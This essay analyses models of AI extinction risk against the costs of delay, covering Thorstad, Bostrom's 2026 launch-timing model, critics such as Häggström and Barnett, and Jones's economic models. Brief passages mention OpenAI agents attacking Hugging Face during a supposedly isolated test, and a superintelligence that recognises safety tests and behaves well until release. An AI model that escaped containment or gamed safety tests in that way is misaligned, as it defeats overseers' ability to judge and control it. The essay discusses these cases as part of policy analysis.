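Bostrom reaches his figure of 10 million years by assuming that humanity will last a billion years if it survives this danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023), without disputing the total view or expected value. He supposes that every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, people who get through this century can expect five centuries of value, including the present one. Removing all of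 this century's risk has a one-in-five chance of saving those five centuries, so its expected value is one century.

Removing this century's risk is still worth one century of human life if the risk is lower. At 1% a century, survivors can expect a hundred centuries, but there is only a 1% chance of losing them. The risk removed is *r* and the value it threatens is one century divided by *r*, so the product is always one century. In this model, greater danger doesn't make safety work more valuable, as people who call AI extremely dangerous usually think it does, because the same danger in every later century shortens the future and cancels the gain. With a constant risk of 20%, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth only five years of human life. To expect a billion years, humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century.

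Thorstad next supposes that the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Under that assumption, cutting a 20% risk to 18% is worth 4.5 centuries, which is still far from astronomical. If the risk is 0.2% a century, the same proportional cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries. With a risk of 20% and no growth in value, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

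The usual reply is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control their technology. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds 160 centuries to humanity's expected future. The argument works only if the dangerous period is short. If it lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction adds only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before the safe period begins.

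Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is coming. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser are vague about how, and new technology may create dangers faster than people learn to manage the old ones. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those are a very small part of the risk that pessimists fear. A few colonists on Mars could do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

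However, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will itself end the time of perils, for instance by preventing wars and detecting engineered diseases. Binder's rule assumes that it will. If superintelligence would make humanity safer, Thorstad's constant risk no longer applies, and the future that superintelligence puts at stake may be very long. Developers who promise such lasting protection therefore cannot dismiss the loss of that future as too speculative to count. If superintelligence would not make humanity safer, one of the main reasons for building it disappears.

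Rejecting Bostrom's conclusion also requires great confidence that the future will be dangerous. Someone might see only a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in ten million per century after two centuries at 20%. If it does fall that far, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160,000 centuries, so the reduction has an expected value of about 1,600 centuries. A 1% chance is low, but people insure their homes against much less likely events. Thorstad has shown that a high risk today does not by itself make safety work astronomically valuable, but he has not shown that the risk will stay high.

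### Whether delay makes humanity safer

Nobody can foresee most of the effects of a present choice on people a thousand years from now. For example, a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Longtermists answer that extinction is an exception, because its effects are permanent. If everyone dies in 2050, we can be sure that nobody will be alive in 3000, even though we can't predict what politics would otherwise be like then.

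That answer addresses what follows extinction, but leaves open whether slowing AI down would make extinction less likely. A pause could give researchers time to learn how to control AI. It could also allow less careful developers to catch up, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is abrupt when work resumes. If a pause is as likely to raise the risk of extinction by a percentage point as to lower it by one, the expected loss of future lives is the same with or without a pause, so the number of future people gives no reason to choose either option.

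Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower technological progress can increase the total danger. Many risks depend on what technology exists, and they last as long as humanity remains at that stage. If weapons and medicine never advanced, even a small yearly risk would eventually destroy the world. Richer societies can also afford to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise with technology at first and fall later. If risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, but if it does, faster progress brings the safe period closer.

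This gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils, which makes Bostrom's long future more plausible. It also casts doubt on a general slowdown as the way to reach that future. But the argument is about progress in every field together, and speeding up vaccines while slowing down the engineering of viruses may be better than changing the pace of both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that the effect of acceleration is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. In the simplest case, each new development carries a one-time risk, so reaching the same developments sooner does not change the total risk.

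The danger from superintelligence seems to lie more in building the first such machine, which could kill everyone, than in how long humanity stays at that level of technology. A delay reduces the danger if researchers use the time to make the machine safer, and otherwise only postpones it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, and the most favourable of those results assume that governments weigh safety against consumption correctly. The best case for safety before speed is therefore a case for slowing superintelligence in particular, for as long as the delay produces better ways to control it, while medicine and other protective technologies go ahead.

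### If there is no reason to create happy people

Narveson holds that nobody loses by not being born, so the 10²³ people who might live in the supercluster don't count. Bostrom considers this view in the last part of his 2003 paper. He first assumes that nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would then be bad because it would shorten the lives of the 6 billion people alive at the time by an average of 40 years. He places this loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would still be very important, but it would no longer take precedence over everything else.

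On Narveson's person-affecting view, the benefits of speed could outweigh the danger if they were large enough, whereas on the total view they are nearly always negligible. Narveson's followers could not easily restore the case for safety by appealing to the welfare of people born later because, as Bostrom notes, almost any choice with large effects on the future raises the non-identity problem by changing who is born.

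If people who are unsure which view is right multiply what is at stake on each view by their confidence in it, the total view wins even if they give it one chance in a million of being true. This is the problem of tiny probabilities again, applied to moral theories instead of disasters. People can refuse to decide by the largest number and still treat the possible loss of future generations as a substantial reason for caution, but they then have to judge how much weight to give it without a formula.

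Bostrom next drops the assumption that everyone now alive will die before humanity settles space. Advanced technology might halt ageing, and given the poor record of technological forecasting, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this happening in our lifetimes below about 1%. People who survived might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. They would lose that prospect if humanity went extinct, which makes safety more important than before, but they would also lose it if they died of old age while waiting. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh the danger of dying in a catastrophe against the danger of dying before the technology arrives. The second danger is a reason for speed, though the total view almost entirely overrides it.

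## The deaths that delay would cause: Bostrom's 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper written more than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate whether people now alive have more to fear from launching superintelligence too early or too late. He considers only those people and leaves future generations for later work. He finds that the living could often expect longer lives if superintelligence came soon, even at a risk of extinction that most people would find appalling.

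Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, say that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom answers that everyone will die without it too. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure these diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play are safe. He instead compares our situation to that of a patient with advanced heart disease. A bypass operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many healthy years. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but each day she waits adds to her chance of a fatal heart attack.

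Bostrom's patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has decades. A closer comparison would be a healthy woman of 33 considering a dangerous operation now for a condition that will kill her at 73. She has far more to lose, and more time to wait for a better surgeon. Either patient also decides for herself and risks only her own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone.

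### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97.1%.

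The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now gives people a better expectation than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality of life before and after the launch, the break-even risk is again 97.1%. It rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good. It falls to 33.3% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives because ageing turns out to be hard to stop.

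These figures depend on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in a hundred gets it and the rest keep their 40 years, the average after a successful launch is 53.6 years, and the break-even risk is 25%. The other 99 would face that risk for no gain.

The formula also treats a failed launch as instant death for everyone. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of building such a machine could be higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%. That follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living. Critics have objected that people at the mercy of a hostile machine, or of a few people who control an obedient one, could be worse off than the dead.

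### Choosing a date

The choice is rarely between now and never, because safety research may lower the risk while people wait. Let p₀ be the risk from AI today and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. If superintelligence is launched after *t* years, a person now alive can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she then gains. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

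Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best moment comes after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The formula gives the values in the table.

| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | People now alive who survive the wait | People now alive who survive both the wait and the launch | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
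| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 29.5% | 88% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 18.6% | 79% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 | 6.1% | 61% | 57% | 813 |
| 38 | 0.9% | 39% | 38% | 561 |

At a risk of 18.6%, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. During that year about 2.5% of people would die, and launching at the start of the year would have had an 81% chance of saving them. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting no longer helps.

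The table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives 9.4 years for this case. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because the danger soon becomes small. If research cuts the risk by just 1% a year, people now alive do best to launch at once and accept the 50% risk, since most of them would die before waiting made much difference. The table and the formula disagree in one case, a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, where the table gives a wait of 14.3 years and the formula gives 31.4.

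The same starting risk and rate of research give a very different answer if the goal is the survival of the species. Under Binder's rule, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%. Waiting is much less dangerous for the species than for each person in Bostrom's model, who has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Binder noticed this difference in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even higher risks.

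However, Bostrom's model exaggerates how fast people die. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The model's annual rate of 1 in 40 is over three times as high. That rate matches the average number of years people have left, but it spreads their deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die in old age, decades from now. If we put 0.75% into the formula, the best wait is about 20 years and the risk at launch is 6%. The true optimum would be somewhat sooner, but still well over nine years away, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. So even people who care only about the living have reason to wait a good deal longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

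### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds three assumptions about what people want. Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is, and for them he uses a discount rate of 3% a year, which doesn't include the chance that they will die first. Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer, so he assumes that a year of life after the launch is worth two years now. Finally, a tenth extra century may be worth less to a person than the first. The table shows the effect of these assumptions when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

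| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

In the pure longevity model, discounting makes the best launch date later, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries people could gain, while the danger of dying at the launch is close. But when life after the launch is much better, discounting makes the best date earlier, since impatient people want the good life to start soon. If life becomes twice as good, discounting shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7.

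A better future can justify only limited haste, because it makes the launch's success as important as living to see it. In this example, people who discount at 3% should wait about three and a half years, until the risk has fallen to 34%, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good.

Bostrom says that his basic result still holds after these changes. This is fair for the waiting times in the table, but discounting greatly lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18 years of full value and one of 1,400 years is worth only 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk were 50% and research could not reduce it, people with this discount rate would do best never to launch.

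To allow for caution, Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Based on health economics research, he assumes that the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss, but she would accept a gamble with a 40% chance of immediate death and a 60% chance of doubling her remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that gamble too.

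In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to the paper, Häggström says he thinks ordinary people are far more cautious than this. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and reject even 1%. He cites no survey, but people's reluctance to risk decades they can count on for centuries they can hardly imagine is evidence about what they want, and Bostrom's settings may not capture it.

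### Pausing once the machine exists

So far the model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's more detailed version has two periods, one before the technology exists and one in which developers have it but hold it back. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second period, because researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities in their work, and then to slow down as the easy discoveries run out.

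In one of his scenarios, the machine already exists, and the risk of launching it falls at a rate of 70% a year for three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is to launch after 1.3 years, when it has fallen to 26%. If it starts at 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

This version also gives a reason to hurry before the machine exists. Bostrom's advice is to develop it quickly and then pause before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the technology is five years away, the risk is 50%, and research lowers it by only 5% a year until then. If developers could have the machine immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule.

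Rushing to build superintelligence makes sense only if developers can contain it while they study it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test that was meant to be isolated. If the danger begins when a superintelligence first runs, rather than when developers release it, building it sooner brings the danger forward and leaves no safe period to study it.

The best length for a pause also depends on how fast people die during it. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise the death rate, for example through new biological weapons, than to lower it quickly, since new medicines need long trials. But a breakthrough against ageing would greatly reduce the harm of waiting, even if it had not yet arrived. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence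 in 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see it.

This possibility could overturn the case for haste, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely it is. Critics object that he models progress in safety research in great detail but hardly models progress in medicine. He has replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He adds that this is another reason to pause late rather than early. It is also a reason to use less dangerous AI for medicine before building anything that could kill everyone.

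In his last version, nobody knows how dangerous the machine is. Its initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the machine each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a machine with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. By the first test, the seven possible risks average 40%. A pass lowers this estimate to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%.

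Developers can then launch early if the machine keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing postpones the launch by a little over a year on average and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are better off overall because fewer die waiting. The gains are small, at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and rather crude.

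Bostrom also assumes that a dangerous machine is more likely to fail safety tests. But a machine that recognised a test and behaved well until its release would pass every time, and each pass would make its makers more confident that it was safe. He does say that testing is worth little unless the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### Whether the worst off should want haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. A sick man of 80 may die within a year or two, so he loses little if an early launch fails and gains enormously if it succeeds. A healthy woman of 20 has time to wait. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose than people who are content.

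Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should therefore favour an earlier launch than people who count everyone's benefits equally. He thinks his argument holds for people in poor countries too. Those countries have younger populations, which could be a reason to prefer delay, but life expectancy there is so much lower that their people still have fewer years left on average.

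The argument depends on who counts as badly off. One could object that the old are better off because they have already had many years of life. Bostrom finds it more plausible that what matters is the total length of a life. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die of a genetic disease at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years so far.

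A stronger objection is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer is no great benefit. If so, the centuries that superintelligence might add would be worth less, and the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, would count for more than the old. The best launch date would then be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that long lives seem unattractive now only because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year to spend the rest in excellent health.

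That is a good reply to the claim that old people gain little from living longer. But Bostrom measures how badly off people are by what would happen to them without superintelligence. A prioritarian could look instead at how people's lives actually turn out. If a failed launch kills a five-year-old girl, this prioritarian should give her lost decades extra weight, because she has lived less than almost anyone else. If the launch succeeds, the largest gains go to people who end up living over a thousand years. On this measure, prioritarianism is a reason for caution, and it is unclear whether that reason is stronger than Bostrom's reason for haste.

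### Grandparents, grandchildren and the unborn

People care about more than their own survival. An old man might prefer a later launch than would suit him personally, for the sake of his young granddaughter. Bostrom replies that she may also want an earlier launch for his sake, and concludes that these concerns roughly cancel out.

Suppose the grandfather can expect 10 more years and the girl 70, and each has a constant yearly chance of dying to match. If the risk from a launch is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date under the formula is in about four months for him, at a risk of 48%, and in 14 years for her, at a risk of 11%. If each cares as much about the other's life as about their own, both will choose a launch in about four and a half years, which is also the date that maximizes the sum of their expected years. Their love brings them into agreement but does not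 change the total, so Bostrom is right as long as their affection is equal.

The old may well care more about the young than the young care about the old. Many parents and grandparents would give up their own lives for a child, and few of them would want the child to do the same for them. This difference would strengthen the case for delay.

People also care about future descendants. A woman of 60 may hope for grandchildren, and that hope counts against a gamble that could prevent them from being born. Her dead great-grandparents give her no matching reason to favor an early launch, because it cannot help them. Häggström says that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis leaves this out. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have such preferences, but he does not add them to the model. His argument about love within families therefore works only for relatives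 who are alive today.

Children born during the delay are a harder case. After a nine-year delay, over a billion people who do not exist today would be alive, and the launch would put them at risk too. On Narveson's view, most of them don't count now, because the launch affects which children are born.

If we do count them equally, the case for an early launch mostly disappears. If births keep pace with deaths, 8.3 billion people will be alive to benefit from a successful launch whether it comes in 9 years or in 38. Waiting raises the chance that they survive it from 81% to 99%, and the only remaining drawback is the small chance that humanity dies out first. Binder's rule therefore applies again, and the wait is 38 years.

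Bostrom's defenders could reply that this treats people as replaceable. A woman who dies of cancer in year ten, just before the cure arrives, is not compensated by the birth of a child who will benefit from it. That is a serious objection to simply counting people. But by the time of the launch, those children will be as real as she was and will have as strong a claim not to be killed. A planner who ignores them now is choosing a level of risk for millions of people whose interests he would have to count if he made the same decision nine years later.

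In Bostrom's basic model, counting each new generation does not postpone the launch for ever, although he suggests that this could happen if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer delay. The best level of risk depends on how fast people die and how fast research progresses, so a new generation with the same death rate would choose the same 18.6% risk. Even people with 70 years ahead of them would launch at 11% risk, provided that research kept reducing it.

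### Whether delay kills

Some advocates of fast AI development say its opponents are responsible for deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was not allowed to exist.

Andreessen's claim that delaying AI is murder cannot be right as it stands. A government that cuts a research budget may delay a cure, but nobody charges its ministers with murder. Murder also requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow down AI usually want to save lives. Andreessen also leaves out the deaths that AI might cause. If delay is murder because people die as a result, launching an AI that kills people must be at least as bad.

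Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues more carefully that if he had cancer and someone prevented the development of a cure until it was too late, that person would have harmed him. He answers the objection that regulators merely fail to provide a benefit by saying that a law against developing AI uses force. He compares such a law to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, as opposed to a surgeon choosing to retire.

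Barnett is right that a ban is an act and that its supporters are responsible for it. But whether stopping a surgeon is unjust to the patient depends on what else the operation would do. If it had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the city, the police would be right to stop it, even though the patient would die. Barnett accepts that his case depends largely on his belief that the risk from AI is low. He also rejects the argument from future generations, because it would make everyone now alive count for almost nothing compared with the enormous number of possible people. The deaths caused by delay can outweigh that argument only if superintelligence is unlikely to kill the people now alive.

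### How to read the 97%

Many readers took Bostrom's paper as a recommendation to accept enormous risks. One critic asked them to imagine that superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The simple model rates this outcome the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, since Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of people killed. Nearly everyone would call the certain killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares about humanity's future, because it would probably leave no survivors.

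Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk below which an immediate launch would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of his simplest model, and that he does not present it as acceptable. That model ignores how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Even his later models leave out much that matters. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same.

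The difference between killing and allowing progress offers little defense to the people who build the machine, because a company that launches a system it believes may kill people is doing more than allowing progress. The 97% example also shows a flaw in judging a launch by average life expectancy alone, since the average can rise even when nearly everyone dies. The flaw remains at lower risks. In the timing model, the best launch carries an 18.6% risk, which in expectation means killing over 1.2 billion of the roughly 6.6 billion people alive today who would still be living then.

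Häggström mainly objects to how Bostrom uses his assumptions. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only existing people mattered. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and postponing the one that includes future generations, even though misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he finishes it. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

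Bostrom has told critics that he would not defend the exclusive focus on existing people as the correct moral view. He regards it as one of several considerations, which should carry weight but not decide the question alone. He also distinguishes what is in people's interests from who should make the decision, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the choice to the patient. When a critic predicted that people would quote the paper without its qualifications, he said this was plausible and had happened to much of his work.

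These replies are consistent with the paper, which says that it does not support any particular policy. But it also calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future people are ignored. A reader who remembers only that comparison and the slogan about the harbour will think the argument supports haste more than it does. Still, Bostrom's critics cannot fairly say he invented the interests he describes. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure does lose something by waiting, and a moral view that gave this no weight would also be incomplete.

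### How a pause could backfire

A pause that would help if carried out perfectly might not help in practice. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of superintelligence. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may lose credibility.

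An incomplete pause could cause other harms. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing to reduce the danger. Development could move to secret projects, less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would push research into the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. The parties to an international agreement might cheat, or come into conflict over suspected cheating.

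A pause could also be too effective. Enforcing it might require a system of control that made the world more authoritarian. A temporary ban could become permanent, and nobody would ever receive the benefits of superintelligence. During the ban, people would still face the dangers of existing AI, without better systems to help. If chips and algorithms kept improving in that time, AI progress might be explosive once the ban ended.

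Bostrom also worries about the politics of a pause. An economic slump could make people more hostile to one another, and some campaigners could turn to violence. AI companies might become defensive and sideline their own safety researchers. Talk of a pause could even convince governments that AI is important enough to race for. He concedes that a failed campaign might do some good, such as winning more money for safety research.

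He gives no probabilities for these dangers, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of the dangers also exclude each other. For example, a ban strict enough to end AI development for ever would leave little room for secret projects. A list of the ways rapid development could go wrong would be at least as long. The list is most useful for designing a pause, since a fixed end date or international inspections would reduce some of the risks.

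Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says the lead is currently no more than a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3 years in his example and much shorter than the nine years in his basic model. A longer pause would need rival companies or governments to agree, and he thinks such agreements carry more of the dangers on his list.

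## Economic growth against extinction: Jones's model

Bostrom compares deaths from AI with deaths from ageing. AI companies also promise wealth, and in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that wealth could justify. In his model, a planner chooses how long humanity uses a powerful AI to maximise everyone's expected wellbeing. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone.

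In the simplest version, all the growth and danger occur at once. If the yearly risk is δ and the planner chooses T years of use, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Survivors then consume e^(0.1T) times as much as people do today, forever.

Jones weighs the gain against the danger by putting a dollar value on a year of life. He uses about $250,000 for the United States, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, another year of AI reduces people's expected future years by 1%. Each of those years is worth six times what they consume in it, so the loss equals 6% of their consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner goes ahead. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, so she never starts.

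At 1%, she continues until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, at which point the loss and the gain are equal. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists describe with the number γ (gamma). When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

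| γ | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The planner is so much more careful when γ is 2 because wealth can then improve life only up to a limit. Jones (2025) gave the example in a talk that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. On his scale, death scores 0, a year at today's American consumption scores 6, and a year of unlimited consumption scores 7. Unlimited consumption would therefore make life only a sixth better, and few people would accept a large risk of death for that.

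The simple version of the model overstates the case for AI because it assumes that, without AI, consumption would stay at today's level forever. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also make people 55 times richer in about 200 years.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second version includes ordinary growth of 2% a year. Humanity now faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts AI, and the planner accepts that risk if it is below a cutoff. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or makes everyone infinitely rich at once. It may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

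| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth is not worth a risk above 7.1%. Moving from a score of 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven if life would otherwise stay as it is, but ordinary growth would eventually supply half of that benefit, which halves the acceptable risk. Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with logarithmic utility would accept almost any risk for infinite wealth, and much of economics assumes a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which examines a danger that grows with the economy, also finds that a planner with a γ above 1 accepts very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

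Longer lives justify taking more risk because extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and with a 1% death rate on top, the planner values the future as if it lasted 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67 years. She would then accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the longer lives alone, since a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50. Unless γ is close to 1, the case for a large gamble therefore depends almost entirely on medicine.

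### Discounting people who live later

Economists discount the future for two reasons. The first is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. Jones accounts for this through γ. The second is pure time preference, which counts people's wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. The economist Frank Ramsey rejected pure time preference in 1928 as ethically indefensible and attributed it to a weak imagination.

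Climate change revived the dispute. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, solely to account for the chance that humanity would no longer exist. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%, to match the returns people demand on investments. A good year of life a century from now counts for 90% of one today at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's side has a strong argument that money invested at market rates might do more for later generations than money spent on cutting emissions. But that argument does not apply to extinction, because investments cannot benefit people who never exist.

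In Jones's simple version, neither the discount rate nor population size matters. Everyone who would ever live either shares the extra wealth or loses their life to the AI, so adding a trillion descendants multiplies the gain and the loss equally. With logarithmic utility, a planner who looks ten years ahead and one who looks a billion years ahead would both stop after 40 years.

In the second version, later generations matter more because they would become rich even without AI. Population growth works like a negative discount rate, since each year there are more people to benefit. Jones lowers the discount rate, after subtracting the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

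The 91% arises because every later generation would live longer. Jones also holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, but his argument does not depend on this. If the same number of people are born each year and live 200 years instead of 100, the total years of life double. A planner who takes the total view and does not discount the future would therefore accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

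In "Astronomical Waste", the total view led to extreme caution. It has the opposite effect in Jones's model because his planner must adopt AI now or never. If she could wait, a ten-year delay would lose only about 5% of the value of a successful launch at the lower discount rate. She should therefore wait even if ten years of research would reduce a 50% risk only to 47%. Jones agrees that waiting may be best while the risk is falling, and says that calculations like his apply once it can fall no further.

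### The price of safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). This reasoning gives no weight to future people.

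The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The optimal amount averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In the central case, counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the optimal amount to 29.5%.

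These percentages seem too high for Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and by his figures it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The formula appears to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the central case is zero.

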